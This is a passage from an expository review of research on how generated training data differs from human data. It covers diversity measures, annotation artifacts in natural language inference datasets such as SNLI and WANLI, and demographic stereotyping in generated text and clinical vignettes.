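Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee. With this kind of prompt, Tulu-70B's diversity score for poems stayed around 30% through every stage of post-training. The tuned model could evidently still write varied poems, but rarely did when asked for one at a time.

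The researchers also tested the method on training data. They had two generators write 1,000 maths questions each, trained small models on them and measured accuracy on maths tests. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8%. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions requested in lists of five raised it to 34.3% and lists with probabilities raised it to 36.1%. About two thirds of the improvement over single requests therefore came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, which is another reason to doubt that the probabilities matter much.

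More variety doesn't always mean less bias. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name an American state, the models mostly repeated a few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a set of states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state occurs in a large collection of web text. This is a success if the aim is to recover what the model learned in pretraining. But the web doesn't mention places in proportion to their populations, so a dataset that matches the web will have the same gaps in representation.

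### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that combining several generators may not restore variety well, because their favourite answers may overlap. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, mostly drawn from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Similarity is near 1 for texts with very similar embeddings and near 0 for unrelated texts.

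A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. With a sampling method meant to encourage more diversity, at a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8.

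Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause. The models may have learned from similar web data or from each other's output. If they learned from each other's output, a developer who trains one model on data from several generators may be getting much the same data from all of them.

These similarity scores overstate how alike the ideas in the answers are. Random pairs of answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request have a lot in common, even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above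 0.8. The original study found scores above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label each metaphor in the answers of those 43 models, and found a river in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%. In answers they collected from 15 newer models, a river still occurred in 81%. The models therefore concentrate on one metaphor, but they also use many rarer ones. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

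Neither team has a comparable set of human answers, which is the largest gap in the evidence. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers, but suspected that a language model had written most of them. The two studies therefore show that models' answers are alike, but not that they are more alike than people's.

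### What diversity measures miss

Researchers measure diversity in three main ways. They count distinct words or phrases, compare embeddings (higher similarity means less diversity), or check how many groups or valid answers a dataset covers. These measures can give conflicting results, as they do for Yu and colleagues' newspaper articles.

| Measure | Human articles | Simple prompt | Varied prompts |
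|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 70,800 | 20,600 | 21,400 |
| Average similarity within a topic | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Average similarity across the dataset | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on the data | 83.8% | 75.5% | 81.3% |

The varied prompts produced a vocabulary only 4% larger than the simple prompt did, but they changed the geography of the articles almost completely. Articles on the same topic became less alike, but articles in the dataset as a whole became more alike, probably because tennis articles and budget articles now came in the same few styles and from the same six continents. Anyone who looked only at the third row would conclude that the varied prompts had reduced diversity.

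Counting distinct words doesn't detect repeated ideas. A thousand stories can use a large vocabulary and still all be about a lonely lighthouse keeper. The count also depends on the number and length of the texts, so a fair comparison needs datasets that are similar in both.

Embeddings are better at recognising the same idea in different words, but they also respond to style, length and topic. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors in the role of a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding measure, which roughly counts the independent directions in which a model's answers vary, rose by 66%. The number of different ideas, adjusted for how common each one was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Embeddings can also miss social bias. Changing "he" to "she" throughout a story may hardly alter its embedding, so a set of stories with no women could score almost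 as high for diversity as a balanced one.

Coverage is a more direct measure. In the version Zhang and colleagues use, it is the share of known correct answers that appear at least once in a given number of responses. Researchers need a complete list of the answers or groups to look for, because they can't detect the absence of a group that isn't on it. Coverage also ignores how often a group appears, so ChatGPT's newspaper articles covered Africa by this measure although fewer than 1% were set there. A representation gap is more informative because it uses each group's share, but it doesn't measure how the texts portray the group.

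### Fewer rare cases, or a stronger stereotype

Concentration can reduce the number of rare cases without strengthening any link between a group and a trait. The invented datasets below each contain 1,000 news stories.

| Dataset | Stories set in Africa | Of these, about conflict | Of the others, about conflict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Fewer rare cases | 10 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
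| Stronger link | 100 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

The second dataset has 90% fewer stories set in Africa than before, but those that remain are no more violent. The third has as many as before, but Africa is now associated with conflict. Asking for more stories set in Africa would help with the underrepresentation in the second dataset, but in the third it would only produce more stories with the same association.

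The first problem can still lead to the second. If 30% of stories about Africa concern conflict, a random set of 100 will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and a set of ten by about 14. A model that learns about Africa from only ten stories may pick up a link that exists by chance.

Sharpening can also strengthen a link directly, but it doesn't always. Suppose a generator describes 60% of male engineers and 40% of female engineers as "brilliant", a difference of 20 points. If sharpening at *T* = 0.5 acts on this choice alone, the shares become 69% and 31%, and the difference nearly doubles to 38 points. If both shares were 60%, both would become 69%, with still no difference. If the shares were 90% and 80%, they would become 99% and 94%, which cuts the difference from 10 points to 5. Concentration makes the groups more alike when nearly everyone in both already has the typical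 description.

A low diversity score is therefore weak evidence of stereotyping. To detect a stereotype, researchers have to compare how often a trait occurs within each group, which requires enough examples of the rarer group. At a rate of 0.7%, a thousand newspaper articles would include about seven set in Africa, too few to tell whether ChatGPT portrays the continent differently from the others.

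## Language inference: the closest comparison of human and generated text

To test whether models repeat themselves more than people do, researchers need both to do the same writing task. Language inference comes closest to this. In 2015, researchers at Stanford University paid crowd workers to write hundreds of thousands of short sentences for the SNLI dataset. The workers' instructions still exist, so anyone can give them to a model and compare its sentences with the workers'.

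Language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. Suppose the premise is "Two women are hiking in the wilderness". The hypothesis "There are two women outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Two women are swimming in a pool" must be false (contradiction), and "Two sisters are hiking to a lake" could be either (neutral). SNLI's workers read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote one new caption for each label. MultiNLI, a later dataset with about 393,000 training pairs, used the same method with premises from ten kinds of text, including letters and fiction.

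Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it. "There are two women outdoors" is an entailment for one caption and a contradiction for another. Researchers test whether the hypothesis reveals the label with a hypothesis-only classifier, which isn't given the premise. The three labels are about equally common, so always choosing the most frequent one is right about a third of the time. Accuracy well above that comes from artifacts.

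### Give-away words in human data

Human-written inference data contain many artifacts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier that counts words and word pairs in the hypothesis, without using the premise. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI's hypotheses and about 53% of MultiNLI's.

The workers had apparently found quick ways to write a hypothesis for each label. For an entailment, they made the caption vaguer, so a dog became an "animal" and a beach became "outdoors". For a neutral hypothesis, they added an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason for what someone was doing. For a contradiction, they wrote that nobody was there or that everyone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced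 Sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example in which every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction.

Length was another clue, because neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailments short. The workers also wrote some entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailments contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. A classifier given only the hypothesis can't detect this overlap.

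Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that this example primed the workers to write about animals, the outdoors and purposes. If so, a model given the same instructions could pick up the same habits without learning them from people's text.

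An example can contain an artifact and still be correct. "Nobody is in the pool" is a valid contradiction of a caption about a boy swimming, so a reviewer who checks examples one at a time would accept it. Deleting the suspicious examples may not help either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes and become a clue to those.

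### The crowd workers' instructions, given to models

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B the crowd workers' instructions word for word, followed by a description of the output format that repeated the example about the dogs. Each model wrote three hypotheses for each of about 44,500 SNLI captions, producing 133,629 training pairs. The researchers compared these pairs with part of SNLI.

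They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. They also checked the labels of 300 pairs from each dataset by hand, and dropped a fourth generator, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. The last column below comes from an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), and shows how well a classifier trained only on the crowd workers' hypotheses did on each set.

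| Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Hypothesis-only accuracy, trained on the same writer | Hypothesis-only accuracy, trained on crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 92.7% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% | 88% |
| Llama-2 70B | 89.7% | 91% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% | 65% |

By this measure, all three generated datasets are more biased than the human one. GPT-4 had the most accurate labels of the three models, but its hypotheses were the easiest to classify without the premise. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but GPT-4's greater accuracy evidently didn't prevent artifacts in its hypotheses.

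The main reason is repetition. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 generated, and "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times in Mistral's. GPT-4 used the word "swimming" 16,281 times, and 92% of those uses were in contradictions, enough to put the word in about a third of all its contradictions. The crowd workers' most common give-away word for contradictions, "sleeping", was in only about 3% of theirs. Both activities contradict most captions, but the workers used many different ones.

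A few words are often enough to identify the label of a generated example. When Proebsting and Poliak limited a simple classifier to the ten most informative words, it was more than 60% accurate on each generated dataset. On the human data, it was barely better than always choosing the most common label.

Some of the models' give-away words resemble the crowd workers', such as vague words in entailments ("person", "activity") and details about feelings or aims in neutral hypotheses ("enjoying", "practicing"). Other give-away words probably came from the prompt. Mistral used "There" 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments, and the prompt's example of an entailment begins with that word. "Couch" is a give-away for contradictions in Mistral's data, and it appears in the prompt's example of a contradiction.

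The most surprising result in the table is that a classifier trained only on crowd workers' hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on other hypotheses by crowd workers (72%). GPT-4 seems to have used some of the same shortcuts as people, but more consistently. It might have learned them from human writing in pretraining, or followed the same instructions in the same way. It might also have learned them from SNLI itself, which has been online for years. Proebsting and Poliak found that the generated hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same captions, and a manual review of thousands of them didn't suggest paraphrasing. But GPT-4 could still have picked up SNLI's style without copying its sentences.

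If GPT-4 learned these tricks from people, its prior knowledge made the artifacts worse instead of correcting them. That explanation fits the other two models less well. The classifier trained on crowd workers' hypotheses was slightly less accurate on these models' hypotheses than on human ones, so more of the models' artifacts were their own. A classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored 96% on other GPT-4 hypotheses but only 65% on human ones, so GPT-4's data also contained cues that people don't use as reliably.

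The comparison was not entirely fair to the models. SNLI's workers were told not to keep reusing the same sentence, but a model that handles each caption separately has no access to what it wrote for the others. SNLI also had many workers, who could ask questions, while each generated dataset came from one model and one prompt. The sampling settings, a temperature of 0.75 and a top-p of 0.9, both favour common wordings. The 96% is a result for GPT-4 used in the simplest way. A prompt that listed earlier answers and asked for something different might have lowered it considerably.

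### Imitating difficult human examples

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, got nearly the opposite result with an older and weaker generator. They gave GPT-3 examples that people had written, kept the generated pairs that looked most useful for training, and had people label them. They called the resulting dataset WANLI, short for "Worker-and-AI NLI".

The process had four steps:

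1. The researchers trained a classifier on MultiNLI and picked out the quarter of the examples on which its confidence in the right answer varied most during training. These ambiguous examples tend to contain fewer artifacts than ones that a classifier learns quickly.
2. For each ambiguous example, they found four others with the same label that the classifier represented in a similar way. They showed all five to GPT-3 and asked for another pair of sentences with the same relationship.
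3. They removed obvious failures, including 79,278 pairs in which the two sentences were identical. They kept the half of the remaining pairs on which the classifier's predictions had varied most.
4. Two crowd workers reviewed each of 118,724 pairs. They could revise it, discard it or leave it alone, and they chose the label without being told which one GPT-3 had aimed for.

For example, in one human-written pair, the premise was that a part had a 5% probability of having no defects, and the hypothesis was that it had a 95% chance of having a defect. GPT-3 copied this reasoning but changed the subject, writing a premise in which 1% of the seats were vacant and a hypothesis in which 99% were occupied.

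WANLI contains 107,885 pairs, about a quarter as many as MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and compared the results. One of their tests was HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen created in 2019 to detect models that rely on word overlap. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis only half of the time. A model that treats overlap as proof of entailment will therefore score about 50%.

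| Measure | MultiNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only accuracy, with datasets of equal size | 49.6% | 41.6% |
| Premise-only accuracy | 33%, by design | 42.9% |
| Accuracy on HANS after training | 78.1% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy on MultiNLI's own test pairs after training | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| Share of place mentions that are in the United States | 26% | 46% |

WANLI's hypotheses are about half as predictive of the label as MultiNLI's, measured by improvement over guessing. Training on WANLI instead of MultiNLI also improved results on all eight outside test sets, by 2 to 29 points (11 on HANS). It lowered the score on MultiNLI's own test pairs, but this is less worrying than it looks because some of MultiNLI's artifacts help there.

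WANLI has weaker artifacts than MultiNLI, but its premises can help predict the label. MultiNLI's premises can't, because each one appears once with every label. In WANLI each pair has its own premise, so certain kinds of premise can appear more often with certain labels. WANLI also contains new give-away words, such as "second" and "was", which have no obvious connection to the labels they predict. And the United States accounts for a much larger share of the places mentioned in WANLI than in MultiNLI.

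The choice of difficult examples can't explain the whole improvement on HANS. Liu and colleagues also trained the model on subsets of MultiNLI the same size as WANLI. The model scored 71% on HANS after training on a random subset, 75% after training on the most ambiguous subset, and 89% after training on WANLI. Using difficult human examples therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points between the random subset and WANLI. Training on WANLI and all of MultiNLI together gave 82%, less than with WANLI alone, perhaps because the easy human examples taught the model the old shortcuts again.

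### What the reviewers changed

Reviewers revised only 3.54% of the pairs in WANLI, so GPT-3 wrote most of the text. Typical revisions removed repetition or clarified whom a pronoun referred to. The number is low partly because the researchers kept a revision only if both reviewers had revised the pair. They set this rule because reviewers who revised freely in pilot rounds often brought back the same artifacts that earlier crowd workers had produced.

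The reviewers had more influence through the labels. The filter had kept equal numbers of pairs for each intended label, but they labelled only 15% of the final pairs as contradictions because GPT-3 had often failed to write one. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had learned mostly from coherent text, in which a sentence rarely contradicts the one before it. The intended labels would have been wrong for many examples.

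Human labels also have limits. When the two reviewers chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random. Two of the researchers labelled 80 of these disputed pairs and agreed on only 49% of them. Readers may disagree, for example, on whether a crime rate that has fallen "by almost half" has fallen by half. Another reviewer would probably not have settled such cases.

The study's biggest gap is that Liu and colleagues did not test the steps separately, because each test would have required another large dataset with human labels. We don't know how good WANLI would be with random seed examples, without the filter or with GPT-3's intended labels. WANLI is good evidence that a dataset of mostly generated text can have weaker artifacts than a human-written one, but it doesn't show that GPT-3's knowledge was the reason.

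### Does generated data strengthen the overlap shortcut?

Zhang and Pavlick tested whether training on generated data makes a model rely more on a shortcut it already uses. They expected generated data to improve results on MultiNLI but worsen them on HANS.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI to write a premise and a hypothesis for a given label. They removed only the generated pairs with the wrong format, which left 1.8 million. The classifier was also Llama-2-7B, with an added layer for choosing a label. They first trained six versions of it on 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or all 391,722 of the human training pairs. They then trained each version further on about 18,000, 36,000 or 73,000 pairs, either human or generated.

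On MultiNLI, enough generated data helped the less trained versions about as much as human data did. The versions that had already seen many human pairs gained little from either kind. The predicted pattern, with MultiNLI accuracy rising and HANS accuracy falling, appeared only in the version that had started with 20,000 human pairs. The version that had seen all the human pairs also did noticeably worse on HANS, but its accuracy didn't fall steadily as the amount of generated data grew. In most settings, extra human data raised HANS accuracy more than generated data did, or lowered it less.

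A deliberately biased control showed that the test could detect a strong shortcut. For this control, Zhang and Pavlick selected generated pairs so that every entailment had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Models trained on it did worst in almost every test, and their accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer. Ordinary generated data had no such effect, though a test that detects a perfect correlation could still miss a weak one.

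The researchers' counts help explain why the effect was weak.

| | Human pairs (MultiNLI) | Generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailments with complete word overlap | 2,139 of 130,541 (1.64%) | 24,360 of 631,992 (3.85%) |
| Neutral pairs with complete overlap | 69 | 690 |
| Contradictions with complete overlap | 172 | 1,504 |
| Share of all overlapping pairs that are entailments | 2,139 of 2,380 (89.9%) | 24,360 of 26,554 (91.7%) |

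Overlap was more than twice as common among entailments in the generated data as in the human data, which fits the idea that generated data are less varied. But it was also about twice as common among the other labels, so it was only a slightly better clue to entailment. A generated training set would therefore contain more examples of the shortcut both working and failing than a human set of the same size. At these rates, a human set of the largest size used, 24,360 pairs per label, would contain about 400 overlapping entailments and 45 overlapping pairs with other labels, compared with about 940 and 90 in a generated set.

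This is a real example of the previous section's distinction between making a pattern more common and strengthening its link with a label. If Zhang and Pavlick had counted only the overlapping entailments, the generated data would have looked more than twice as biased.

Most versions of the model were first trained on human data and already had some of MultiNLI's artifacts, so the experiment mainly shows what further training on generated data adds to those artifacts. Zhang and Pavlick note that other biases may behave differently.

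### Why the studies disagree

The three studies used different generators in different ways and did not all measure the same thing.

| | Proebsting and Poliak | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and Pavlick |
|---|---|---|---|
| What guided the generator | Written instructions with one fixed example | Five human pairs, chosen anew for each prompt | Fine-tuning on MultiNLI |
| Filtering | None | Kept pairs that were hard for a classifier | Format only |
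| Source of the labels | The prompt | Human reviewers | The prompt |
| Artifacts measured | Words in the hypothesis | Words in either sentence, and results on HANS | Word overlap, and results on HANS |
| Generated data compared with human data | Much stronger artifacts | Weaker known artifacts, some new ones | Slightly stronger artifact, mixed results on HANS |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies tested for different biases. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect word overlap, and HANS can't detect give-away words, such as the mention of swimming in a third of all contradictions. Zhang and Pavlick didn't look for such words, and their generated pairs may contain many of them. The accuracy figures also aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different classifiers and different human datasets.

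The prompts probably explain much of the rest. Proebsting and Poliak gave their models the same example every time, while Liu and colleagues used tens of thousands of different sets of examples. Freer sampling can't account for WANLI's weaker artifacts, because Liu and colleagues sampled from a narrower range of likely words, with a top-p of 0.5 instead of 0.9. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) found that generated inference examples were often too simple, and that prompting for more complex ones improved a trained model's results on unfamiliar test sets.

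The examples in WANLI's prompts also supplied variety from human writing, so it is hard to credit GPT-3 alone. They came from MultiNLI, and WANLI would not exist without that human-written dataset. But people had written the ambiguous examples along with many more easy ones, and the researchers could choose just the ambiguous ones for GPT-3 to imitate.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a generator to match the human data, including how often each pattern occurs, so it is unsurprising that Zhang and Pavlick's generator reproduced the link between overlap and entailment at almost the same strength. Proebsting and Poliak's models were given only instructions, with no human dataset to match. They had also been through post-training, which can make a model's answers less varied, while Zhang and Pavlick started from a Llama-2 model that had only been pretrained.

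Human labelling seems a less likely explanation for the missing give-away words. It does matter when a generator doesn't write what the prompt asks for. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), GPT-4 wrote hypotheses for mathematical sentences and later classified 41.4% of its own "neutral" pairs as entailments. But when Proebsting and Poliak checked GPT-4's captions, 99% of the neutral labels and all of the contradiction labels were right. Relabelling those pairs by hand would have changed almost nothing, and "swimming" would still have given away the label.

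A filter could have done more, because it can remove a correct example for being too easy. Liu and colleagues' filter favoured pairs on which a classifier trained on human data was uncertain. Hypotheses with familiar give-away words were probably easy for that classifier to label, while those with new ones, such as "second", probably were not. This may be why WANLI has fewer of the known artifacts but some new ones, though that is a guess without separate tests of each step.

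### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated any of these three comparisons in full with models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-4, Llama-2 and GPT-3 are several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current generators. Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that the problem has not disappeared.

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, used GPT-5.2 to write inference examples about Southeast Asian culture. In a pilot set of 2,400 pairs, common words were again tied to particular labels, so they introduced a long list of rules. The hypotheses for one premise could differ in length by at most four words, contradictions could not simply add "not", and neutral hypotheses could not use "might" or "possibly".

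They also tested every pair with two classifiers, one that used word counts and one that took both sentences as input, and discarded or rewrote any pair that either classifier got right. Only 2.07% of pairs passed the first round. The other 98% did not necessarily contain artifacts, because the second classifier could also have used the sentences' meaning. Native speakers then changed 8.89% of the labels. There is no human-written version of the dataset, so we can't tell whether people would have produced fewer artifacts on the same topics.

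*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) is the closest thing to a repetition. The researchers took new sentences from Wikipedia as premises and had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write the hypotheses using two prompts. One contained MultiNLI's instructions and some of its human examples. The other ruled out the best-known give-aways, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the labels matched.

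A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 54.3% on MultiNLI and 65.5% on the 168 generated pairs in MultiNLI's style. The human cues therefore worked better on the models' hypotheses than on people's, the same pattern as GPT-4's 88%, though smaller. With the prompt that ruled out known cues, the score fell to 41.9% on 148 pairs. The difference between the two prompts is far larger than the margins of error, which are 7 or 8 points. The same two models could produce data with stronger or weaker human artifacts than MultiNLI, depending on the instructions.

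Current models can also use these cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from the new pairs and asked eight language models to label what was left. Every model kept more of its above-chance accuracy on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the others. When the nouns were left in, the models correctly labelled 93% to 98% of the pairs without known cues, so they didn't need the cues to do well.

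Those pairs could still contain artifacts despite the low score, because the classifier had learned only the cues that people leave and would miss any peculiar to GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. Finding those would require training a classifier on the models' hypotheses, as Proebsting and Poliak did, and 148 pairs are too few for that.

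## How generated text portrays people, compared with human text and population figures

Proebsting and Poliak directly compared stereotypes in the hypotheses that people and models wrote for SNLI's photo captions. For each set, they listed the words that occur unusually often alongside "man", "men", "woman" and "women". They left out words already in the photo's caption, since the writer of the hypothesis had not chosen them.

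### Words that go with men and women

They ranked the words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*w*₁, *w*₂) = log [ *p*(*w*₁, *w*₂) / (*p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂)) ]

If 200 of 1,000 sentences contain "woman" and 10 contain "baking", about two would contain both by chance. If six do, the ratio is 0.006 / (0.2 × 0.01) = 3, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. A PMI of 0 means that the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and a negative PMI means that they occur together less often.

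The table gives some of the top words from each set.

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Linked with "woman" or "women" | Linked with "man" or "men" |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | mascara, lipstick, knitting, yoga, cakes | wrestling, tractor, poker, suits, cars |
| GPT-4 | ballgown, oven, baking, heels, shopping | shaving, mowing, suits, football, gym |
| Llama-2 70B | makeup, nails, knitting, tea, socializing | beard, golf, guitar, football, ironing |
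| Mistral 7B | cradling, newborn, sewing, groceries, shopping | boxing, sparring, horse, fighting, football |

Proebsting and Poliak conclude that the generated datasets contain gender stereotypes similar to those in the human dataset. If anything, the models' lists for women contain more terms for housework and childcare. There are a few exceptions, such as "ironing" in Llama's list for men. Llama and Mistral also tended to add "scientist" in entailments when the photo's caption mentioned a woman.

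These lists don't measure how strong the stereotypes are overall, because PMI favours rare words. In the example above, if "ballgown" occurred in three sentences, all of them about a woman, its ratio would be 5, and it would rank above "baking", which occurs with "woman" twice as often.

The researchers also tested whether each link could be due to chance. Nine of the 40 top words in the human lists passed the test at the 1% level, compared with 26 in GPT-4's lists. GPT-4's associations aren't necessarily stronger, since it repeats itself more and a link between common words is easier to confirm. But a model trained on GPT-4's hypotheses would probably be exposed to the same few associations more often.

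The results for race and age were unclear. The words most associated with terms such as "African" and "Caucasian" were mostly "is", "the" and "a". Terms for old people were associated with synonyms in entailments and with "young" or "children" in contradictions, as expected from the task. For captions that mentioned Asian people, GPT-4's list included "sushi" and "tourists", but neither association passed the test.

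The generated data may look less stereotyped partly because the models mentioned race much less often than the crowd workers did. A dataset that rarely mentions race can rarely link a race with a trait. A model trained on such data also gets few examples of text about people of different races.

### Hindi text before and after a rewrite

Measuring the strength of a stereotype requires a score for whole groups of words. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) applied such a score to a corpus of about 540 billion generated tokens in ten Indian languages. For much of this corpus, a model received an extract from a web page and wrote a related text, such as a textbook chapter or a blog post, so the researchers could compare the generated text with its source.

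The researchers trained word embeddings on each set of texts, so that words used in similar contexts got similar numbers. They then measured whether negative words such as "extremist" were closer to Muslim terms ("mosque", "Quran") than to Hindu ones ("temple", "Gita"), and whether positive words showed the opposite pattern. They did the same for caste and for skin colour, which they call race. The resulting effect size is 0 if the texts link both groups equally with good and bad words, and the researchers treat values above about 1 as strong.

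| Association | Web source | Generated Hindi textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Islam, more than Hinduism, with negative words | 1.43 | 1.14 |
| Marginalised castes, more than upper castes, with unpleasant words | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| Dark skin, more than fair skin, with negative words | 1.46 | 1.29 |

All three associations weakened, although two are still strong. "Beggar", for example, became much less tied to marginalised castes. Some individual words moved the other way. "Capable" went from being slightly closer to marginalised castes to being slightly closer to upper ones.

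The fall in the caste score is the most convincing. Manoj and colleagues also scored a separate sample of generated textbooks, and got 1.30 for religion, 0.73 for caste and 1.46 for skin colour. That skin colour score is the same as the web source's, so the fall in the table may just be variation between samples. The fall for religion is about half as large in the separate sample as in the table.

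The change of style may also explain some of the improvement. Across seven styles of generated text, the religion score ranged from 0.67 for articles written in the voice of an invented person to 1.73 for how-to guides, a far larger gap than any difference in the table. Textbooks written by people might also be less hostile than the web, but the researchers didn't score any. They also didn't compare the generated text with its source on gender. In the generated text, the link between careers and men scored between 0.92 and 1.58 and was strongest in stories.

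*Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) summarises an older study by Fang and colleagues (2023), who compared English news articles generated by seven models with articles from the New York Times and Reuters. The generated articles were substantially biased against women and Black people, and ChatGPT's were the least biased. The result is mainly of historical interest because the models included GPT-2 and an early LLaMA. Fang and colleagues also used the newspaper articles as their reference standard, so generated news could at best have equalled human news.

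### Patients who fit the textbook too well

Health statistics show roughly who gets each disease, so generated descriptions of patients can be compared with them instead of with human writing. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for clinical vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients used to train doctors. They ran ten prompts 100 times each for 18 conditions and compared the generated patients with American figures.

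GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in how common diseases are among demographic groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. In GPT-4's vignettes, 97% of the patients with sarcoidosis were Black and 81% were Black women. Among patients whose gender GPT-4 gave, women made up 97% of those with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis. GPT-4 generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, but it overrepresented them in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made little difference, so the sampling settings were not the main cause.

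Later models have not clearly improved. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which some racial group's share was off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
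| Conditions in which the gender split was off by more than 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median over-representation of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |

The GPT-4 column comes from Zack and colleagues' published results, not from a new run. The newer models' prompts also specified a US population, which should have helped them match American figures. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group but gave no percentages. Reasoning of this kind could make the exaggeration worse, because a model that chooses a Black patient whenever a disease is more common in Black people will do so whether they make up 45% of patients or 90%.

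The same problem could explain why telling a model to follow the statistics doesn't help much. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) instructed five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign patients' race according to real American distributions and to avoid stereotypes. Every model's patients still differed significantly from the real distribution for all ten diseases tested. Docking and colleagues suggest including earlier cases in the prompt, since the model can't otherwise see them.

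### Exaggeration or a false belief

Heart disease cases help show whether a model is exaggerating a real difference between men and women or has learned a false one. For *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025), Krieger, Hameed and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 1,000 cases for each of 15 heart and circulatory conditions. In GPT-4's cases, 90% of heart failure patients were men, compared with about half of real patients.

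If GPT-4 had learned that heart failure is evenly split between men and women, sharpening would have left the split even. It must therefore have learned a skewed picture of who has heart failure, or at least of who appears in a typical case report. Krieger and colleagues point out that women have historically been under-represented in heart research, so the skew may have come from the medical literature.

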